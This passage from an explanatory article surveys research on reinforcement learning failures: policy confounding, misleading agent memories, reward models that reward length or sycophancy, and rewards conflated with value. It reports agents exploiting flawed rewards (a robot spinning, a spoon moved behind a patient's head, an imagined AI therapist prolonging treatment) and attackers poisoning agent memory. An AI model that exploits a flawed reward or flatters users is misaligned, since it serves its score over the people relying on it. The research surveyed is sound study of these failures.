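With $Q$, the 99 successful visits strongly reinforce moving right, and the one failure hardly counts against it. With advantages, the failure counts as much as the 99 successes together, so a policy that ignored the key would receive no net push toward or away from moving right. The network can improve only by using the key as an input to treat the two cases differently.

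Using the advantage doesn't change the exact gradient, meaning the average update over unlimited data, because the effects of subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state cancel out. Suppose an agent moves right nine times in ten. Each move right changes its preference for right by an amount proportional to 0.1, and each move left changes it by an amount proportional to −0.9. Over ten typical moves, a constant subtracted from every value contributes an amount proportional to $9 \times 0.1 - 1 \times 0.9 = 0$.

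This cancellation can fail in real updates, which use small batches. Suau's PPO agents used batches of 32 samples. Even if all 32 were independent and came from cell 6, about 72% of batches would contain only visits with the key, compared with about 4% for batches of 320. Updates based on $Q$ would then keep reinforcing the usual move, making visits without the key rarer still, until the agent may never see them again.

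In Suau's experiments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well on and off their usual route in all three grid worlds, while agents trained on $Q$ did poorly off their usual route. REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, gave similar results. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages also kept using a variety of routes, while those trained on $Q$ settled on one route per colour. So part of the benefit may come from more varied data, in addition to the weighting of individual cases.

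### Why did PPO fail in the earlier experiments?

The PPO agents in the 2023 experiments also used advantages, yet they failed. Suau attributes this to the way most versions of PPO normalise the advantages in each batch, by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose a batch contains only visits with the key, and half of its advantages are 0 and half are 0.02. Advantages this small mean there is little left to learn from the usual route, but normalisation turns them into −1 and +1, which makes the update as large as it would be for an important discovery.

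Suau tested this explanation by training PPO on the key corridor with and without normalisation. When started near the door without the key, the agents trained with normalisation failed and the others succeeded. PPO without normalisation can therefore avoid the habit while learning only from its current policy's data, so its reliance on that data can't be the only cause of the earlier gap between PPO and DQN.

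Larger batches also helped agents trained on $Q$ in the key corridor and Diversion, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze. If an agent never leaves its two routes, even a very large batch contains no counterexample.

The advantage function also can't supply cases that never occur, though it can give rare ones more weight. The theorem also assumes that $Q$ comes at least partly from observed returns. If $Q$ were also estimated by a network that ignored the key, neither term of the advantage would account for the key. Suau tested only three environments, all designed to produce policy confounding, and so makes no claim about larger tasks.

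### Rewarding an agent for disproving its own model

If random actions are unlikely to expose a false correlation, the agent can deliberately look for situations that would. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) trains an agent to find evidence against its current causal model of its environment.

In one grid world, the agent's health falls at every step and rises when it eats food. Keys open chests, which give the reward. In two of the three layouts, the agent usually picks up a key before it reaches the food, so its health tends to rise while it has a key. The food sensor also sometimes shows food where there is none. A model that uses both the key and the food sensor therefore predicts health better than one that uses the sensor alone, even though keys don't affect health. To find the mistake, the agent has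 to use up its key by opening a chest and then eat without one.

Volodin and colleagues first let the agent act at random and fit a linear model that predicts each variable from the previous values of all the variables. They then give the agent a temporary reward for challenging the model, train it with PPO on that reward, add the new data and fit the model again. They tried three temporary rewards:

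- **Loss:** the agent earns more when the model's predictions are more wrong.
- **Edge:** the agent tests one arrow in the model. If the model says that keys raise health, the agent earns reward for having many keys and low health.
- **Node:** the agent earns reward for setting one variable to a chosen value while keeping everything else as it was.

Their aim is a model that no behaviour can disprove. If $L_\pi(G)$ is the prediction error of the model $G$ on data from the policy $\pi$, the best model is

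$$G^* = \arg\min_G \max_\pi L_\pi(G)$$

The model that uses keys has a low error under ordinary behaviour but a high error once the agent eats without a key. The model that uses only the food sensor is somewhat inaccurate everywhere, but no policy can make it fail badly, so it is the better model under this definition.

In the layout with randomly placed items and no built-in order, random behaviour was enough to find the true model. In the other two layouts, random behaviour and ordinary reward-seeking almost never found it, while agents given the temporary rewards found it more often over 10 runs. In the fixed layout, the Loss reward did best because it doesn't require choosing which arrow or variable to test. With the Edge and Node rewards, agents learned quickly once the right arrow or variable was being tested, but they stopped finding good policies as the environment became more complex.

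Volodin and colleagues also prove that random behaviour is enough in principle if some model fits the environment perfectly. Random actions will eventually match those of any other policy, so their data will contain evidence against every wrong model, but this can take a very long time. If reaching a revealing state takes 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, a random agent succeeds about once in a million attempts. When no model fits perfectly, as with the unreliable food sensor, these rare successes may also have too little influence on the fitted model.

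In the key corridor, the agent could receive an Edge reward for being near the door without the key, which is the case that random noise failed to produce. However, all the variables, including useful combinations of them, were defined by hand, and success was judged by whether the model was correct. The experiments didn't test whether an agent with the corrected model would earn more reward.

### When a learned simulator leaves the usual route

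Some agents learn a world model, a simulator that predicts the next state and reward, and use it to plan or practise. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes two ways an agent's own behaviour can mislead it when it changes its policy.

In the first case, the world model is wrong about places the agent has rarely visited. In the example, every action in one region has a negative reward, but the old policy hardly ever went there, and the world model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 for part of it. The error barely affects the model's average accuracy, which is measured on the old policy's data. But an agent that plans with the model will go straight to that part of the region for the predicted reward.

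The second problem is called a confounding policy update. Suppose an agent reaches state $s_2$ nine times in ten and state $s_3$ otherwise, and its network treats the two as the same. This is harmless under the old policy because the agent takes an action that is worth about the same in both states. The agent then discovers another action that earns 2 in $s_2$ but loses 20 in $s_3$. If it switches to this action without learning to tell the states apart, its average result is $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 20 = -0.2$. Network inputs that were good enough for the old policy are therefore inadequate for the new one.

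Delgrange and colleagues limit how much the policy can change at once. For every action, the ratio of the new probability to the old must stay between $2 - C$ and $C$, where $C$ is slightly above 1. The new policy then visits roughly the same states as the old one, so the old data remain informative. Under further conditions on the world model, they prove that the real improvement is at least the improvement the model predicts minus an error term. They also prove that states with different values are likely to remain distinguishable if the model's errors are small.

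For agents that look far ahead, these guarantees require very small updates and a very accurate model. $C$ must be below $1/\gamma$, so at a discount factor of 0.99 an update can raise an action's probability by only about 1% of its current value. The error term also multiplies the model's average errors by at least 200 times the average episode length. With episodes of 100 steps, an average reward error of 0.0001 could cancel a predicted improvement of about 2.

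Their practical algorithm, DeepSPI, is less strict. It subtracts the world model's prediction errors from the advantage, then uses PPO's method of discouraging large policy changes. They tested it on a small maze similar to the example with $s_2$ and $s_3$, using images as input. PPO's network gave the two critical cells the same internal representation, and its agent earned about 4.8. DeepSPI represented them differently and earned about 8.

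DeepSPI also scored better overall than PPO on 57 Atari games with some randomness added. This shows that the method works in larger tasks, but not that it works by preventing policy confounding, since better prediction could help for other reasons. A variant that trained its policy entirely on experience simulated by its world models had a lower median score than PPO, so the models were not accurate enough to replace real experience.

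### Language-model agents that learn from their own records

Agents built on large language models often save notes about earlier tasks and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a new task. Even if the model's weights never change, its inputs come increasingly from its own past behaviour. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes two ways this can entrench a mistake. A misleading note stays available long after the conversation that produced it, and if the agent acts on the note, the result may become another note that seems to support the first.

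In one of the paper's examples, an agent does household tasks in a simulator called ALFWorld. When the task is to heat something, the agent retrieves notes that mention the microwave, and the correct action is to go to the microwave. The type of task determines both which notes the agent retrieves and which action is correct. The agent may therefore learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved note mentions one, even if the current task doesn't involve heating.

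The paper distinguishes confounders that appear in the agent's records, confounders that don't, and colliders. An agent can create a collider by choosing which notes to save. Suppose it saves only its successful attempts, and an attempt can succeed because the method was good or because the task was easy. Among the saved attempts, poor methods will be correlated with easy tasks, even if the two are uncorrelated across all attempts.

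The benchmark searches for such patterns in records from four sets of tasks and builds test questions that trigger them. The table gives ALFWorld results for one language model, Qwen3.6-27B, with no memory and with each of four memory systems. The last three columns show how often the agent's reasoning relied on each kind of false pattern.

| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Recorded confounder | Unrecorded confounder | Collider |
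|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Every memory system made the agent more accurate on ordinary tasks and more likely to rely on false patterns. The systems retrieve notes associated with the current task, and a misleading note can be as strongly associated with it as a useful one. However, an agent without memory has no misleading notes to retrieve, so its low rates of relying on false patterns are partly a result of how the comparison was set up. The test questions are also designed to trigger these patterns, so the rates don't show how often agents rely on them in ordinary use.

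The paper also measured accuracy in the steps after an agent retrieved a misleading note. Accuracy fell, then partly recovered in some cases, which shows that one bad retrieval can affect several decisions. These results are weaker evidence for the proposed feedback loop, in which the agent's mistakes produce new notes that cause further mistakes.

The proposed remedy, CAMEL, changes how the agent stores and retrieves notes. Memory systems commonly represent each note's content as a list of numbers. CAMEL subtracts the average of the notes written in the same situation, which removes much of what they share only because of where and when the agent wrote them. Whether a note is saved depends on how much it differs from existing ones, regardless of whether the attempt succeeded, so success no longer acts as a collider. At retrieval, CAMEL identifies directions in which the numbers vary more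 between situations than within them, then prioritises notes whose relevance changes little when the query shifts in those directions.

With the language model Llama 4 and G-Memory on ALFWorld, CAMEL reduced reliance on recorded confounders from 41.9% to 22.9%, on unrecorded confounders from 57.6% to 38.3%, and on colliders from 34.2% to 15.8%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 83.4% to 91.0%. CAMEL was less effective against attackers who knew how it worked, though accuracy stayed above that of an agent without memory. These attackers could spread misleading evidence over many situations, so that no single average contained enough of it for CAMEL to remove. In G-Memory, which stores notes as a network of linked items, they could also imitate the links of a real causal chain, since CAMEL leaves those links unchanged.

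## Why do reward models learned from human judgments reward the wrong features?

The agents in the last section received correct rewards but learned misleading ways of predicting them. For some tasks, such as being a helpful chatbot or feeding a patient gently, nobody can write down a correct reward, so the agent depends on a reward model fitted to human judgments. If that model rewards the wrong features, even an agent that maximises its reward perfectly will behave badly.

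### From choices to scores

People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to give each one a number. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$ and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice. For a prompt $x$ and answers $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

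Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. In robotics, people compare recorded episodes, and an episode's score is the sum of the rewards at its steps.

Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two.

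Adding ten points to the score of every answer to the same prompt doesn't change the differences between those scores, so the data can't determine the absolute scores. This ambiguity is harmless when a chatbot only has to choose between answers to one prompt, but correlated features cause a more serious ambiguity.

### When length and quality rise together

Suppose a reward model can use the quality $q$ and the length $\ell$ of an answer, with $r = aq + b\ell$. If length equals quality in every training answer, the difference between two scores is

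$$a(q_A - q_B) + b(\ell_A - \ell_B) = (a+b)(q_A - q_B)$$

The loss depends only on the sum of the weight on quality, $a$, and the weight on length, $b$, so a model that weights only quality ($a=1, b=0$) fits exactly as well as one that weights only length ($a=0, b=1$). More answers of the same kind won't distinguish these two models, and neither will a test on held-out answers from the same source. A penalty on large weights would favour $a = b = 0.5$, which still rewards length.

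The difference appears when engineers train a chatbot to raise its score. They usually add a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for departing from the original chatbot $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two equally good answers are equally likely at first, but one is three units longer. With the length-only model and $\beta = 1$, the longer answer becomes about 20 times as likely as the shorter one, so length increases without any improvement in quality.

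Comparing a long, poor answer with a short, good one would show the error in a reward model that scores answers only by length. But such pairs can be rare, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that limited preference data can't distinguish the true reward from incorrect alternatives.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured what happens when the correlation is strong but imperfect. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, then trained reward models on subsets in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees. The models saw only the texts and the choices based on the true reward. They were tested on new answers with the same correlation as in training,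 and on answers with a negative correlation.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The problem hardly shows up on the ordinary test, but accuracy on the reversed answers falls by almost seven points. The correlation is 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback collection. Both features are part of the true reward here, so a reward model can go wrong by giving relevant features the wrong weights, even if it uses no irrelevant ones.

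### High accuracy and useless robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* as the first systematic study of this failure. They use "reward misidentification" to mean that a learned reward predicts preferences well on test data but leads to poor behaviour when an agent maximises it.

Their main tasks were Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target, and two simulated care tasks, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They recorded episodes from a skilled robot that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time, and labelled each pair of episodes using a known true reward. The largest dataset had 52,326 pairs. They then trained one robot on the reward model and another on the true reward. Each cell in the last three columns lists the result for the robot trained on the reward model first.

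| Task | Test accuracy | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave the worse robot the higher score. The agents had therefore found behaviour that the model rated highly, and the fault was in the model.

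In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model's inputs also included distractors such as the joints' speeds. Joint speed correlated slightly with high reward in the training data, so the model learned a small positive weight for it. Spinning pushed speed so far beyond its usual range that it outweighed everything else despite the small weight. The behaviour improved drastically when the researchers removed all the distractors, and it got worse the more distractors they left in.

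Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input was a relevant one. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In nearly all the recorded examples, the spoon approached from in front of the face, where this distance shrinks as the signed difference in position falls. The model learned to reward a lower signed difference, so moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head scored higher than feeding the patient.

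Noise in the judgments made the robots' performance collapse, even though the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. One simulated user chose between episodes with Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better one, and so mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse robot performance than models trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy.

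Using a larger network didn't reliably fix the problem either. In one comparison, the larger network's reward was closer to the true reward in the training situations but further from it in the situations the robot went on to visit. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for leaving the training situations, but it performed even worse.

Reward models don't always fail this way. In a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the reward models trained on the two larger datasets roughly agreed with the true reward. Speed was one of their inputs, so they had little need to combine inputs. In an itch-scratching task, by contrast, a scratch counts only if contact, movement and force all meet certain conditions. The reward model had all the necessary measurements but still failed until the researchers added an input that directly indicated a successful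 scratch.

### When the judge knows something the model doesn't

Tien and colleagues also removed the food's position from the reward model's inputs, while the simulated judge still took the food into account. The reward model put more weight on the spoon's position and on irrelevant joint angles instead, and the robot trained with it brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. The robot succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the inputs included the food's position.

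A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the reward model needed an input that the policy did not. Designers who give both the same inputs because a good policy can manage with them may leave out something the human judgments depend on.

In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt (2018) explains why more data don't fix a model that omits a relevant variable. His example is a model that infers what people like from the drinks they buy. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the records don't include the temperature. The model may attribute the effect of temperature to another variable that correlates with it. Its estimates of people's tastes may also become less certain, or the estimated values of the drinks may move closer together so that chance can account for more of the choices.

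Steinhardt distinguishes mis-specification from overfitting, in which a model has too little data for its complexity. A mis-specified model can't represent the true relationship whatever its parameters, so the best fit depends on where the data come from. For example, the best straight line through the curve $y = x^2$ has a slope of 1 if the $x$ values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 3 if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. More data from the same range would make the estimate of the slope more precise, but the line still wouldn't match the curve.

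Preferences are also difficult to model because nobody observes them directly. Even if a model predicts every purchase, the quantity it labels "the person's utility" may not be their utility. Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions in many situations that could have occurred, including those an intervention would produce. This standard is hard to meet because someone has to decide which situations count and find out what people would choose in them.

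### Choosing comparisons that separate the explanations

One way to apply that standard is to ask people about cases where rival explanations disagree. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) study this in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, for settings where the agent has only recorded episodes and can't collect new ones. They call a reward model's dependence on a spurious feature "reward confusion".

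Their benchmark has six small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, the water is calm when it succeeds, so the reward model may learn to reward calm water. In the other three, the goal's position or colour is misleading in 90% of the training cases.

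Their method, IMPEC, keeps a set of plausible reward models instead of one. It picks the episode whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about which model is right. An episode in which the agent stops halfway with calm water is a good candidate, because a model that rewards calm water ranks it high and a model that rewards reaching the goal ranks it low. A person then compares the episode with others to place it in a ranked list. Every pair of episodes at different ranks becomes a labeled comparison, so 20 strictly ranked episodes yield 190 comparisons from far fewer questions.

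| Task | Standard method | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Empty room, water | 12.90 | 18.13 |
| Moving obstacles, water | 7.17 | 11.78 |
| Lava, water | 8.70 | 17.65 |
| Lava, misleading position | 3.51 | 7.21 |
| Fetch a key, misleading colour | 10.60 | 11.52 |
| Go to a door, misleading position | 1.58 | 1.67 |

The figures are average true returns over five training runs. Much of the gain comes from avoiding complete failures, in which a run settles on the wrong feature. Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong, with p-values of up to 0.1 on most tasks. Every method did poorly on the task of going to the door. One wrong answer can also put an episode in the wrong place in the ranked list, mislabeling many pairs at once.

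### Who asks the question?

For chatbots, the people who judge the answers often write the prompts too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that this can confound the data, much as a doctor's unrecorded impressions confound treatment records. They treat the prompt and the two answers as a treatment and the person's choice as its outcome. Recorded choices then show what people would choose if someone gave them other texts, provided that three assumptions hold:

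1. **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that prompt and those answers.
2. **No confounding:** nothing unrecorded influences both which texts people see and what they prefer.
3. **Positivity:** every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

The third assumption fails for raw text, because almost every possible answer is missing from the data. Two others replace it. A limited set of underlying features must capture everything that affects the preference, and every combination of those features must be possible. The example in which length always matches quality violates the last condition, because long, poor answers never occur.

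The reward model also needs features that describe the prompt. A summary should be more concise than a story, so a model that ignores the type of task can't score conciseness correctly.

Medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them. Because the experts' training is confounded with the topic, a reward model trained on their choices may learn that jargon is good for medical questions in general, although an untrained person with the same question would prefer plain words.

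To measure the effect, the researchers used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which one group of people wrote requests for help and judged the answers for helpfulness, while another group wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and judged the answers for harmlessness. An extended version adds artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as requests for help judged for harmlessness. This let the researchers vary how often the type of prompt matched the judge's objective, from 50% (no confounding) to 100%.

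They compared three reward models, all of which received the judge's objective. The basic model took it as one more input. A second computed features of the text without knowing the objective, then passed them to a separate scoring part for each objective. The third added an adversary, a network that predicts the objective from the text features, and training penalised features that made this prediction easy:

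$$\min_{\theta, w}\max_{\phi}\; L_R(\theta, w) - \lambda L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, \phi)$$

$L_R$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's prediction error, and $\theta$, $w$ and $\phi$ are the parameters of the text features, the scoring parts and the adversary, respectively. The aim is to remove information about the prompt type that only reveals who was asking.

The separate scoring parts helped with mismatched prompts and objectives, and the adversary helped further, especially under strong confounding. At 100% matching, all three models scored just below 55% on the mismatched cases, close to guessing. Because no design can recover preferences that are absent from the data, the researchers recommend assigning prompts to judges at random or deliberately varying the answers' features. They gave the models each judge's objective, which ordinary chat records don't contain.

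### Scoring means as if they were ends

People's choices can mislead a reward model even without irrelevant features or confounding. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but one that assumes she enjoys them more will cook more vegetables.

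In the terms of this subject, Alice's choice reflects the value of eating vegetables, which includes later benefits, and the reward model treats it as immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward $\hat{r}$ conflates the two if, apart from a shift and a change of scale, it equals

$$\hat{r}(s) = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V^*(s)$$

for some $\beta$ above 0. Here $\beta$ is the degree of conflation and $V^*$ is a state's value relative to the best long-run average reward.

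Their example shows that this can be harmful, even though the agent gets credit for progress. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state with reward −1, and from that a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 and an agent that tries to leave the common state has a 1% chance of succeeding at each step. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. The table shows how a conflation of only 3% changes the rewards.

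| State | True reward | Relative value (common state = 0) | Learned reward at β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Under the learned reward, staying in the intermediate state earns 1.9 per step, while the round trip earns 1.0. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state forever, receiving a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. With these numbers, any conflation above about 2% has this effect, because the agent can collect the small false reward at every step but can reach the large true one only rarely.

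The shaping terms in the confounding experiments avoided this problem because they rewarded the change in estimated value between two states. These rewards cancel out when the agent stays put or returns to where it started, whereas a reward for being in a valuable state accumulates with every visit.

Ordinary reward learning can completely conflate reward with value. Suppose people compare two one-step clips that start in the same state, and judge them by how promising the final states are. The Bradley-Terry method attributes the choice to the immediate rewards of those states. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals $V^*$ plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause the failure.

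In an earlier experiment that Marklund and colleagues discuss, an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge had to get past a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from professional transcripts. If it earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for one minute, it may repeat that exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient would leave and the reward would stop.

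The theorem on slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and real reward models are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. But removing distractors wouldn't fix conflation, because the intermediate state matters to the person and so belongs in the model's input. The error is that the model counts some of that state's value as reward.

### Rewriting answers to show what matters

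For language models, the features usually suspected are length, formatting and sycophancy (flattery or agreement with whatever the user believes). Text is easy to rewrite, so engineers can create the comparisons that the original data lack.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Crome for training reward models. A language model first lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite is paired with the original answer, and the reward model trains on these pairs as ordinary preferences, with the better version as the winner.

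Other pairs teach the model what to ignore. Crome takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Two explanations of photosynthesis, one long and accurate and the other short and wrong, are equally useless to someone who asked about train times. The method labels the pair a tie, with the loss

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Nobody has to say in advance that length is the problem, because the tied answers differ in length, style and anything else that varies.

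The main tests used RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. The table gives the accuracy of reward models that are built on Gemma-2-9B and read both answers together. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| Category | Standard model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
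| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Crome had the best average in all six combinations of base model and scoring method, but in three of them it did worse than RRM on difficult chat. It also did better on 21 of 23 tests that change an answer's wording or add irrelevant text without changing its meaning. In another test, each reward model chose one of 32 answers to a prompt. GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better in 45% of cases and the standard model's in 22%, with the rest tied.

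When a weaker language model did the rewriting, the average was still 85.2%, compared with 82.5% for RRM, so the gains don't depend entirely on a very capable rewriter.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, the error grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes perfect rewrites and spurious attributes that don't change when quality does. Real answers often break the second assumption, since making an answer more complete usually makes it longer. The ties with unrelated questions are meant to deal with such cases. In principle, a network could learn to predict these ties by detecting that both answers are off topic, and still reward length in relevant answers. In the experiments, adding ties improved robustness over the rewrites alone, so what the network learns from them seems to carry over, at least in part, to relevant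 answers.

### Penalties against length and flattery

Several methods from 2026 design the reward model to ignore irrelevant features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the model's internal features into a causal part and a non-causal part. The model's average reward for mathematical answers barely varied with length (standard deviation 0.03). When the test answers contained sycophantic phrases, accuracy fell by an average of 1.7 points on familiar data and 1.1 points on unfamiliar data. The length test covered only answers that people had preferred, so we can infer little from it about how the model scores long, bad answers.

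*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) adds a penalty during training and then compares rewritten answers. Extra length did not affect the resulting models' scores when the content was the same, and the scores were more sensitive to whether an answer stayed on topic.

Sycophancy is harder to remove than simpler biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) retested five reward models on questions they had scored correctly, this time adding a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. All five showed statistically significant sycophancy, although the four newer models did much better than the oldest. For simpler biases, engineers can find a direction in the network's internal activity that represents the bias and subtract it. For sycophancy, that direction lies along the one that represents the reward, so subtracting it would also remove useful information.

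Some reward models instead use a readable list of graded behaviours, so people can inspect the weight on each one. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted such a model to preferences that the language model Gemma expressed while following Claude's constitution, a document of principles for Anthropic's chatbot. Sycophancy received a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages it. Imposing a penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced how much the rating of the same content changed depending on whether users said they liked or disliked it. The paper also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours can't have positive weights. Both remedies work only for behaviours that someone has put on the list.

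### When one bias replaces another

Penalising one feature can also push the chatbot towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a standard reward model and subtracted points for length. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words). The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. This is probably because expressions of doubt make answers longer and reward models give confident answers higher scores.

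Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a team that measured only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have reported a success. Sycophancy didn't change significantly either, but a penalty on length could increase it in other systems, because flattering answers can be shorter. In 14,375 answers to people who had described their own bad behaviour, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

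Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule this out. They construct four cases with the same test data and the same reward models before and after the correction. The cases differ only in the chatbot that training starts from. In one the correction works, in another it works but strengthens a different bias, in a third it replaces one bias with another, and in the last it goes too far and lowers the true reward. Even someone who knew the true reward of every test answer couldn't tell these cases apart. Telling them apart requires using the reward models from before and after the correction to train the chatbot or select its answers, then measuring both the true reward and the other biases in the resulting answers.

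None of the 30 published works the researchers surveyed reports all of this. Five show the true reward falling in at least one setting. Another twelve report an improvement after optimisation but don't fully measure the other biases, and the rest don't measure the true reward after optimisation. The researchers recommend testing with at least two different starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together.

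Even this covers only the features somebody thought to measure. If a chatbot is no longer rewarded for length and starts adding headings or invented references, tests of length, confidence and sycophancy may all fail to detect the change. Crome doesn't need a list of spurious features, but its language model must identify the relevant ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think a complete list of relevant features is implausible, and warn that leaving out any feature that affects people's preferences biases the weights of the rest.

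## Can an agent's actions change what it learns to value?

The reward models in the last section learned from judgments that people had already made. An agent that keeps learning while it acts can affect what it learns. It may avoid situations that would correct its values, alter the evidence it learns its reward from, or alter the people whose judgments define that reward.

### Values the agent never tests

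Suppose a diner has one bad meal at a restaurant whose true average is 8 out of 10. She now expects a 2 there, and her usual restaurant is a reliable 5, so she never goes back and her estimate stays at 2. If she had overrated the restaurant, she would have returned and discovered her mistake. Underestimates can therefore last much longer than overestimates.

Some people in online discussions of AI alignment argue that this limits how far new rewards can change a trained agent. Their example is MuZero, a program that learned to play chess well. Suppose its developers train it further with a reward of 1 for sending its king unprotected towards the enemy pawns and 0 for everything else. MuZero has learned to protect its king, so it avoids every position that leads to the reward, and its value function never receives the data that would raise its estimate for an exposed king. MuZero also looks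 ahead by simulating moves, but the same policy guides those simulations.

The value function therefore still rates the king's safety as good, because the agent's own games contain no evidence to the contrary. Policy confounding also occurs because an agent's routine limits what it observes, but in that case the routine creates a misleading correlation. Here, an outdated value keeps the agent from having the experiences that would correct it.

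Exploration solves the problem in theory, because an agent that never stops trying every action will eventually find the new reward. In practice, four things have to be true:

- The agent keeps exploring until it finds the reward.
- It can reach the reward in a feasible number of attempts.
- A bad attempt doesn't end its learning, as a fall from a cliff would.
- The rare discovery has enough weight in training to change the estimate.

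The chess example fails the second condition. If the agent picks a random move one turn in ten and has 30 legal moves, it has a 1 in 300 chance of randomly picking a particular move. If exposing the king takes four particular moves in a row, the agent will randomly pick all four about once in 8 billion attempts. Starting some games with the king already exposed would work much better.

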